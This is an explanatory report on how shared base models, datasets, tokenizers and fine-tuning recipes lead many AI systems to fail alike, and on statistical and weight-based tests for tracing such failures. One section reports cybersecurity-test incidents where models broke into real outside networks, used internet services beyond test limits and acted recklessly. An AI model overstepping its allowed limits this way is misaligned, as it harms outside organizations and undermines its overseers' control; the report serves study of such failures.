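# Tracing AI model failures to shared base models, datasets, tokenizers and fine-tuning recipes

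## How one flaw comes to appear in many AI systems

Several organizations usually contribute to an AI product such as a customer-service chatbot. One collects text, another trains a model on it, a third adapts the model, and a fourth offers the result to customers. Many products share some of the same parts, so when several products fail in the same way, the cause may be a shared part, and an investigator can try to trace the failure back to it. But models that developers trained separately can also fail alike, even with no such part in common.

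A base model is a trained model that others adapt. It may have had only its first training, or its developer may have already tuned it for chat. A derived model is built from another model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Lineage is the record of which weights came from which. Upstream parties supply a part, and downstream parties build on it or deploy the result.

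### From raw text to a deployed product

A shop that wants a chatbot to answer questions about returns might start from an open-weight language model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

The chain begins with a dataset, mostly web pages, books and code. The base model's developer selects and cleans the text, often starting from collections that others have published, so one dataset can end up in models from unconnected companies. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open models, counted more than 500,000 public datasets there in 2025. Outsiders often cannot tell which models contain a given dataset. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads from the site in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

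Models can also share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units (tokens) a language model reads. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. The base model's developer builds or borrows a tokenizer before training starts. Downstream developers tend to keep it, because the model has learned a separate set of numbers for each token, which makes the tokenizer awkward to change. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026), for example, combined raw and chat-tuned versions of two models and kept the raw model's tokenizer in every combination. A tokenizer fault can therefore reach all of a model's descendants, as well as unrelated models whose developers borrowed the same tokenizer.

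In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token across the whole dataset. This costs so much that few organizations do it, and most others start from the models those few produce. Many models therefore share the same base. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of the year. That count covers only models uploaded to Hugging Face. Alibaba puts the total at more than 300,000, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. More companies released open models in 2025 than before, yet a growing share of fine-tuned models was built on bases from five organizations, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

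Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do specialized work. A fine-tuning recipe consists of the tuning data, the objective, the settings and sometimes a reward model, which is a second model that scores answers during training. The base model's developer usually fine-tunes it first. A shop that uses the model, or the shop's contractor, may then fine-tune it again on the shop's customer conversations. Developers share recipes as public code and data, so two products with different base models can have the same recipe.

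Before the shop downloads a model, someone else may have altered its weights again by merging, which combines the weights of several models. The usual methods require all the parent models to be fine-tuned versions of one base model, as *Model Merging* (2026) explains. The 27 models in its experiments all descend from Mistral-7B. A flaw in the base model can therefore enter the merged model through every parent.

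Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The choice of tool can change the result. According to *Scale-QLoRA* (2026), three common export tools round numbers by different rules, and even tools that follow the same rule produced identical bytes on at most 47 of 224 layers. The differences between tools that follow the same rule changed accuracy on a test of banking questions by less than 0.2 percentage points.

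Intermediaries who have never dealt with the base model's developer or the shop often do the merging and quantization. Their versions are widely downloaded. Longpre and colleagues attribute 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025 to lmstudio-community, an account that republishes other developers' models in quantized form, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer.

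The remaining parts sit around the weights:

- The chat template is the fixed pattern of markers that shows the model where each message begins and ends. It usually travels with the model files, so a mistake in it reaches everyone who downloads that copy.
- Filters check what goes into the model or comes out of it. The deployer usually picks them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that the most downloaded one was a detector of explicit images. Products with unrelated main models can share a filter like this, blind spots included.
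- Serving software, such as the open-source program vLLM, loads the weights and answers requests. Whoever hosts the model chooses it. A bug there can affect products built on any model the program runs.

### Three routes to a common failure

**Inheritance** means that the systems contain copied weights. In one modest example, Laufer and colleagues found 146 models descended from IBM's Granite 3.1 language model over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, thirteen as quantized copies and five as fine-tuned versions, and all the later generations came from two of those five. All 146 could have inherited a flaw in the weights of IBM's model. Whether a given descendant still has the flaw depends on what its developers changed.

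**Common exposure** means that developers trained their models separately but used the same data, tokenizer or recipe. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses the case of a small group of qualified people who are missing from a shared dataset. If one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to such a group and three banks train on the same 1,000 records, the chance that the records include nobody from the group is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. All three models may then reject the group's members, because nothing in the records distinguishes them from people who should be refused. If each bank had drawn its own 1,000 records, the chance that all three samples missed the group would be about 5%. Retraining on the same records with a new random seed does not help, but increasing the shared dataset to 5,000 records reduces the 37% to below 1%.

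Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also belongs here. It can pass on a behaviour although nobody copies any weights.

**Convergence** is similar behaviour in models that share no identified component. For example, two developers using their own data and methods may produce models that choose the same tempting wrong answer in a multiple-choice test. This seems to happen more as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even across companies and architectures. Models that share no identified component may still share an undisclosed one, such as a dataset, and an outsider would see the same similarity.

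Two descendants of one base model may also have been tuned on the same public data, in which case a failure they share could have come from either the base model or the data.

### Algorithmic monoculture and the component-sharing hypothesis

Economists and computer scientists studied the dangers of sharing algorithms before chatbots were common. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term draws a comparison with farming, where a single pathogen can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop.

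Kleinberg and Raghavan show that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, they prove that for some algorithms of this kind, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would hire better people on average if neither used it. This happens because the firm that hires second gets the next name on a list its rival has already used, whereas its own evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) bound the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proving for a more general model that the total value of the hires is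 always at least half of the best achievable.

Firms seldom use exactly the same system, but more often their systems share parts. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that if deployed systems share components such as training data or a base model, more people will be failed by all of them. They tested this by dividing the share of people whom all the models failed by the share expected if the models failed independently.

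The hypothesis mostly held for shared data. The researchers trained simple models to predict outcomes such as a person's employment or health insurance, either on the same records or on separate samples from the same source. Average error rates were nearly identical in the two set-ups but, with some exceptions, models trained on the same records failed the same people more often.

Results for shared base models were less consistent. In one experiment on celebrity photographs, one model in each pair looked for earrings and the other for necklaces. Pairs built on the image model CLIP failed less alike than pairs trained from scratch, contrary to the hypothesis that sharing a base model makes failures more alike. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch had seen only the celebrity photographs and picked up that collection's quirks, while CLIP's much larger training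 set guarded against this. If so, the shared photographs did more to make failures alike than the shared base model did. In a second experiment, on text, the most uniform failures came from models that left the base model's weights unchanged, as the hypothesis predicts. But models that kept 99.92% of those weights failed about as uniformly as models in which fine-tuning had changed all of them.

These experiments used small classifiers from 2022, and chatbots may behave differently. Still, the experiments are a good reason to investigate a shared base model as a possible cause of a common failure before concluding that it is the cause, because the proportion of copied weights is a poor guide to the proportion of copied failures.

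### What depends on the route

The route determines which other systems an investigator should check, who can repair the fault and who has to hear about it.

| Route | Systems to check | Who can repair it | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Descendants of the model where the flaw began | That model's developer, then the developer of each descendant | That developer and those downstream of it |
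| Common exposure | Every model that had the same data, tokenizer or recipe, whatever its weights | Whoever maintains the shared part, then each developer who used it | The maintainer and the part's users |
| Convergence | Any comparable model | Each developer separately | Developers in general, since no single supplier is at fault |

If a dataset caused the fault but the investigator blames a base model, the warning goes to that model's descendants and misses unrelated models trained on the same data. An upstream fix also may not reach the products that need it. When a developer publishes corrected weights, the copies that others have already downloaded, tuned and quantized don't change, and cleaning a dataset doesn't fix a model until somebody retrains it.

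### A shared cause outside the model

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into the computers of outside organizations during security tests. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that one testing vendor, Irregular, connected the incidents. The companies confirmed this connection in their statements.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, all involving Irregular's test environment. They occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a mock network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. OpenAI (2026) gives the same explanation for its own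 incident and adds that Irregular had reported related incidents from the same environment at other labs. In a statement to Reuters that appears in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario, where an invented company name happened to match a real web domain. This does not quite fit Anthropic's account, which describes three incidents from three different scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. All three incidents involved an open internet connection.

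Irregular could deal with the immediate problem by disabling the affected test and adding safeguards, without retraining any model, but the models were also at fault. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to behave as intended. It revised that judgment in September, after finding a fourth incident in a test by the same vendor. Anthropic still thought that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it now also found that the models had been reckless and tended to read real systems as simulated. When it recreated this kind of test in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

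OpenAI disclosed the incident at Irregular and a similar one on the same day. In both, one of its models went beyond the limits of a security test and used real services on the internet. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the second test and had deliberately turned on internet access, so Irregular's misconfiguration cannot explain that incident.

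## Checking that it is the same failure and more common than chance

Complaints that several AI systems share a flaw often come from different people, who used different prompts and defined failure differently. Before looking for a common cause, an investigator needs to confirm that the failures are the same and that they coincide more often than they would in unconnected systems.

### Reproducing the failure

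Suppose customers report that three shops' chatbots invent deadlines for returning goods. "Inventing things" is too vague to test. A testable definition would be that the chatbot gives a specific number of days when a customer asks for the deadline and the shop's policy has none. The definition should also settle borderline answers, such as "usually about a month", before scoring starts. The investigator should record the wrong answer itself, because three chatbots that all invent a 37-day deadline have more in common than three that invent different ones.

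Two chatbots with the same failure rate can also look very different if one investigator asks once and another asks hundreds of times. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The study reported that its own method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival method on 31%. But its method drew 392 answers to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the rival drew only one. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 98%.

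Every system should get the same prompts, and the test conditions should be recorded, including the exact model version, the deployer's instructions to the model, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. One answer per prompt is rarely enough. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four fairly small models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start off the random choices). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not always get the same outcome (refusal, partial help or full help). Even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, the outcome varied for 5% to 12% of requests. Some of this variation came from the model that scored the answers, not the model being tested.

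Larsen recommends one sample at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at high ones, and ten when pooling results across temperatures. That is enough to learn what a model usually does, but detecting a rare failure requires many more samples. If a failure happens once in 100 answers, an investigator needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Identical conditions can also create a false pattern. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Within one model, such groups appeared only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest pattern apart from overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. An investigator should therefore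 repeat the test with new seeds, new wording and, in multiple-choice tests, the options in a different order.

The test should also cover systems that nobody has complained about. If the three chatbots share a base model but most chatbots built on other base models invent deadlines too, the failure is not specific to that base model. The unaffected systems are also needed later to estimate how often unconnected systems fail together.

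### Scoring errors that look like shared failures

Whoever scores the answers should not know which system produced them. This applies to people and to the language models that investigators often use as judges. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that false model names shifted preference scores by up to 50 percentage points and could reverse a ranking. Labels can bias a judge even without naming a model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story constraints that models had chosen. The judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another's, regardless of who had chosen them. Without labels, they showed no preference for their own sets.

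Even with blind scoring, measured failure rates can mislead if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge scores 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge raises more false alarms on one system and misses more real failures on the other. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

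Wrong answer keys are a particular danger here because they mark every model that gives the right answer as wrong, so good models seem to fail alike. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) traced about 75% of model errors on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, to badly written or mislabelled questions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 image-recognition models, and for the five most accurate, 42% to 48% of the apparent errors were on images with suspect labels. Trying a second benchmark may not help, since *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that newer benchmarks had copied mistakes from the older ones they drew on. The investigator should read the items that all the systems failed before drawing conclusions from them.

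### How often models give the same wrong answer

Even with careful scoring, unconnected models share a surprising number of mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured this using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models and Stanford's HELM, which includes proprietary models. For each pair of models, they took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. This avoids treating two accurate models as similar just because both are usually right.

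HELM's questions have four options, so two models guessing among the three wrong ones would pick the same one a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%. The observed rates were far higher, with all the model pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on HELM matching more often than chance.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
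| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Chance rate | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Added by having the same company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added by having the same architecture | 0.076 | not included |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.136 |

The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with agreement when the others stay the same. On Hugging Face, sharing a company or an architecture (the design of the network) mattered more than that rise in accuracy. On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much as sharing a company. But many HELM models are proprietary, so HELM has no consistent information on architecture or size, and some of the apparent effect of accuracy may come from characteristics the regression left out.

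The Hugging Face sample also leans towards strong models, because Kim and colleagues started with the 500 most accurate. They then kept at most five from any individual who fine-tunes other people's models. The regressions accounted for 34% of the variation in agreement on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. Some close matches, such as one between a Google model and a Writer model, have no publicly stated explanation.

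### Why accurate models err alike

A weak model misses many questions more or less at random, so its wrong answers are scattered. A strong model's remaining errors are mostly on questions that are very hard, have an especially plausible wrong option, or have an incorrect answer key. Other strong models miss these questions too, whatever their company or architecture. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options may be closer to the truth than others, so that better models choose them more often, and that their measure does not account for this.

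Similar training could add to the effect. Spiro (2026) suggests in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* that models from different companies make similar forecasting errors because they learned from much of the same internet text and their developers tuned them on human feedback in similar ways. Spiro did not test these explanations.

The pattern continues in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the models always fail together. Coming from the same company made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 for pairs of leading models from different companies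 and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

Hossain and colleagues checked whether hard questions could explain the agreement among the leading models. They used the results of five smaller open models to measure difficulty. Adjusting for it barely changed the leading models' average correlation, from 0.465 to 0.467. However, the small models made very different mistakes from the large ones, with a correlation of only 0.07. Questions that are hard for a small model may not be the ones that are hard for Claude Opus 5, so difficulty could still explain much of the agreement.

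### Allowing for difficult questions

To decide whether systems agree more often than chance would predict, an investigator needs a null model, which estimates how often they would agree if they had no special connection. The simplest null model uses only each system's accuracy. If two independent systems are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they are both right or both wrong with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two systems that are each 80% accurate, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%.

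Now suppose that half the items are easy and each model gets 98% of them right, while the other half are hard and each model gets 62% right. Both models are still 80% accurate overall and still independent on every item. But they agree on 96.1% of the easy items and 52.9% of the hard ones, which averages to about 74.5%.

| | Accuracy only | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 67.2% |
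| Both wrong | 4% | 7.2% |
| Total agreement | 68% | 74.5% |

An investigator who expected 68% would find 6.5 points of excess agreement between two unrelated models. The models would fail together almost twice as often as expected, and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.20, roughly what Hossain and colleagues measured among their open models.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much this matters in real data. (Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the Kim study.) The paper uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. The probability of a correct answer is Φ(aθ + d), where θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If θ and a are both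 1, a question with d = 1.05 gives a 98% chance of success and one with d = −0.69 gives 62%, as in the example above.

The researchers find the values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers, then subtract each predicted probability from the actual result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If two models each had a 62% chance of answering correctly and both failed, both differences are −0.62 and their product is positive. If only one failed, the product is negative. For independent models, the positive and negative products cancel out over many questions, so a positive average is a sign of excess agreement.

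In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues applied this to 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face. When they treated all questions as equally hard, they found strong correlations, much as the Kim study's baseline does. When they let difficulty vary, most of the excess correlation shrank sharply, and some strong positive correlations became slightly negative. They entered each answer option as a separate item, so the fit could also account for how tempting each wrong option was. Using whole questions as items instead made little difference.

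### How similar models can hide a shared fault

The models may still not be independent. Nobody knows in advance which questions are hard, so the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. If all the models fail a question because of a shared fault, the method rates the question as hard and does not detect the fault.

In the second experiment, Jo and colleagues fitted the same null model to OpenAI's models alone, which probably have a good deal in common, and found almost no excess correlation. As they added other companies' models, excess correlation appeared among the OpenAI models. They repeated this with 57 small models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and these showed no excess correlation when analysed alone. It appeared only after the researchers added models of other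 types. These got different people wrong, which showed that some of the cases the forests missed were not hard in general.

Making the null model more flexible does not solve the problem either. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of agreement there is a null model that accounts for it. In the extreme case, the null model assigns every system its own chance of success on every question, which leaves no agreement to explain. When they let ability have up to 64 dimensions, the remaining correlations fell towards zero. A good fit therefore does not show that a null model is the right one. The investigator has to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement need no explanation. Agreement due to question difficulty is a sensible choice, but an extra dimension that happened to separate one model family from the rest would remove the evidence the investigator is looking for.

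This seems to have happened on Hugging Face. With two dimensions of ability, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models have some real dependence. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to detect dependence.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five answers per question. For each pair, it used the other 36 models to estimate how likely two wrong answers to a question were to coincide, so that a quirk shared by the pair could not raise its own baseline. Agreement still exceeded chance, with averages of roughly 0.09 to 0.17 across groups of pairs, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. But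 the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so it may not account for both models failing on the same hard questions. In the 80% example, independent models would both fail on 11% of the items that at least one of them misses, but this rises to 22% if half the items are easy and half are hard.

With few failures, the result may be inconclusive even with a suitable null model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 science questions, using a baseline that kept each model's habits in choosing wrong options. One comparison had only 12 questions that both models missed, and the excess agreement on them was not statistically significant.

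### What to report

Anyone who claims that systems fail together too often should name the null model and say what kinds of agreement it treats as normal. Spiro reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, but did not adjust for difficulty. When something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Even two unconnected forecasters would have perfectly correlated errors if they both answered 50% to every question. Spiro compares the 0.77 with the correlation between human forecasters' errors, which is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but this comparison does not show how much of the 0.77 came from surprises.

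The investigator should also list the models, explain how they were chosen and describe what they are known to share. If all of them come from one family, a finding of no excess agreement means little. The investigator should also report how many models failed at once, because averages over pairs can miss this. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 leading models failed on 16 of 480 questions, far more than the average correlation between pairs would suggest. This was still true with only one model from each company.

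A significance test should count prompts rather than answers, because a prompt that makes one system fail is likely to make others fail too. If ten systems each answer 100 prompts, the sample size is 100, not 1,000. Hossain and colleagues compared the two ways of counting, using ten judges' votes on repeated samples of 100 items. Treating every vote as independent gave a significant result in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% when they counted each item once.

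Finally, the report should give the result under each reasonable alternative analysis. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) does this for rough numerical estimates by 15 models. The raw correlation between models' errors was 0.827, but it fell to between 0.60 and 0.69 in versions that limited the influence of extreme answers and removed the general trend for larger quantities. The correlation was substantial in every version, but it was no clearer among models of the same family, so it gave no reason to suspect a common base model.

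For the shops, suppose that two of the chatbots each invent a deadline on 20% of the prompts, and that other chatbots' results suggest the same split between easy and hard prompts as in the example. A joint failure rate of 7% would be well above the 4% expected from their individual failure rates alone, but no higher than differences in prompt difficulty would produce. If both fail on 15% of the prompts, neither null model explains the overlap, and it is worth checking whether the two chatbots share a component.

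## Finding a shared parent model from records and weights

If two shops' chatbots fail on the same prompts more often than the prompts' difficulty can explain, their models may have a common parent. Published documents are the easiest place to look for one. If the weights are available, examining them can confirm or contradict the documents.

### Reading the documents

A model on Hugging Face usually comes with a model card (a page describing it), a configuration file listing its dimensions, and a licence. The uploader can name the parent model in the card's base_model field, but this is optional and nobody verifies the entry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of models on the site documented no parent. The site held 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026.

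Developers also sometimes hide a parent model. In June 2024, outsiders showed that the Llama3-V project had copied much of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

Configuration files give only weak clues about a model's parent. OpenLLaMA has the same dimensions as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently. SOLAR-10.7B has 48 layers, although its developers built it from a model with 32. Licences and copyright notices can show whose code a developer reused, but the developer may have used that code to train new weights.

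An investigator should test each documented link to a parent model and save a dated copy of the page that documents it, because uploaders can edit or delete these pages.

### Testing for copied weights

Before training a model from scratch, a developer sets its weights to random numbers, called its initialization. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that two models started from separate random initializations. Two such models count as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore points to inherited weights rather than shared training material.

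The test relies on a symmetry in language models. Each layer contains a small network with thousands of hidden units. Each unit computes a number from the layer's input, and the layer adds up the units' contributions, so their order makes no difference. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all the weights attached to each, leaves the model's outputs exactly the same.

The order makes no difference in training either. Every position gets its initial random numbers in the same way, and the usual training methods update every unit by the same rule, so training is equally likely to produce the same units in any order. Two separately trained models may contain some similar units, but these would be in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the units without changing their order.

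For each layer, the test works as follows:

1. Measure how similar each unit's weights in the first model are to each unit's weights in the second.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate how closely the positions of the paired units correspond, using a rank correlation.
4. Convert the correlation into a p-value, the probability that a random pairing would correspond at least as closely.

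A random pairing of ten units would put all ten in matching positions about once in 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units. Because each layer's units can be shuffled separately, the layers provide independent evidence, and the test combines their p-values into one.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, comparing all 210 pairs. It identified all 69 pairs that public records showed were related. The table gives some of these results and two for larger models.

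| Pair | Related? | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and the original Llama 7B | No | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B and Amber | No | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B | Yes | Below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llama 2 7B and Llemma 7B | Yes | Below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 70B and Miqu 70B | Yes | Below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

The value 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ is about the smallest that ordinary computer arithmetic can handle. Llemma, a mathematics model, reached it despite 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of what Llama 2 received. The result for Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, confirmed that it descended from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

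Zhu and colleagues ran a control experiment to check that similar training does not cause false alarms. They trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the initialization and the order of the data. The p-values showed no evidence of a relationship at any of four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens.

### Copies with rearranged weights

Someone can hide a copy by shuffling its hidden units after fine-tuning. The model works as before, but the matching units are now in random positions, so the basic test misses the copying.

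Zhu and colleagues' robust test allows for shuffled hidden units. Each hidden unit in these models multiplies two numbers, which come from separate sets of weights called the gate and up projections. The test runs text through both models and pairs their units twice, once by gate values and once by up values. Shuffling moves a unit's gate and up weights together, so in a copied model the two pairings agree even after shuffling.

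The robust test gives no exact p-value. The basic test shuffles one model's units to estimate chance agreement, but in the robust test, shuffling changes both pairings in the same way and leaves their agreement unchanged, so it provides no baseline. Zhu and colleagues instead checked the results on the 141 unrelated pairs. The values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be, while every related pair scored 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less. The test still detected the link between Llama 2 and its fine-tuned descendant Vicuna after the researchers replaced the hidden units in any one of Vicuna's 32 layers with a network trained from scratch.

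The robust test can also compare individual layers of models with different dimensions. Meta had reported making Llama 3.2 3B and 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, or removing some of its layers and units. Zhu and colleagues matched each layer of the smaller models to the 8B layer it came from. In the first layer of the 3B model, the 8,192 remaining units came from all parts of the original 14,336. If an investigator suspects that a flaw is in particular layers, the test can show whether a smaller model kept them.

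Neither version can distinguish a parent and child from two children of the same parent.

### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains several sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. The group alleged that Huawei had converted Qwen into this form and continued training it, a process called upcycling.

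The main evidence was an average correlation of 0.927 between Pangu's and Qwen's weight statistics. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) calculated the standard deviation of the weights in four matrices from the attention part of each layer, which controls how the model combines information from different tokens. This produced four curves per model, one for each type of matrix, showing how the spread of the weights changes from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973.

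Pangu's score of 0.927 means little without knowing what other pairs of models score on the same measure. Two curves that both rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly even if the models share no weights. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so 0.927 was unusual. But they also found that pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which they attribute to natural variation among models with shared training methods. This suggests that similar training can bring a pair close to Pangu's score.

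Later tests of the same measure gave mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report that the measure detected 99.2% of related pairs on the LeaFBench benchmark, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that the scores of independently trained models overlapped substantially with those of different-sized models from the same series. Even a 1% false-positive rate matters when an investigator compares many models and reports the most striking match. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and if all were unrelated, there would be at least one false match about 48% of the time.

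The accusers also found the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei's research division replied that its developers had followed the relevant standards when referencing other open-source code. The notice could have come from reused code even if no weights were copied.

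Huawei denied the accusation, describing the model as "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" in a statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). According to The Decoder, Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend hardware. The Decoder also reported that the accusers' analysis had been deleted from GitHub.

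The correlation was a good reason to run a stronger test, but it did not prove copying. Zhang and Goldstein's own method is one such test. It calculates the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it stores for each token, into the other's. If one model descends from the other, the rotation should be very small, because training is unlikely to rotate all the embeddings together. For unrelated models, the best rotation is essentially random. The method can handle a changed tokenizer by using only the tokens that both models have.

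The method's p-value is d! × exp(−t²/2), where d is the number of values in each embedding and t measures how close the rotation is to a simple reordering of those values. The factor d! accounts for the number of possible reorderings. For embeddings with 4,096 values, t can be at most 4,096, and the p-value falls below 1 once t exceeds about 245, then shrinks extremely fast as t increases. On LeaFBench, the method classified every pair correctly.

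### Searching for an unknown parent

A pairwise test requires the investigator to know which models to compare. Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to compare a model with a database of 37 base models. It downloads only selected parts of the weight files, so checking a model with 7 billion parameters takes about two minutes and a download of 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.

It combines four signals:

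| Signal | What modelDNA compares |
|---|---|
| Spread curves | How the standard deviation of the weights changes from layer to layer, as in the Pangu analysis |
| Small vectors | Scaling factors and biases, which are few enough to read in full |
| Direct samples | About half a million weights from the same positions in each pair of matrices |
| Spectra | The largest singular values of each sampled matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs and do not change when someone reorders its rows or columns |

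Comparing weights sampled directly from two models is often enough to show whether they are related. A copy of Mistral-7B quantized to about four bits per weight had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

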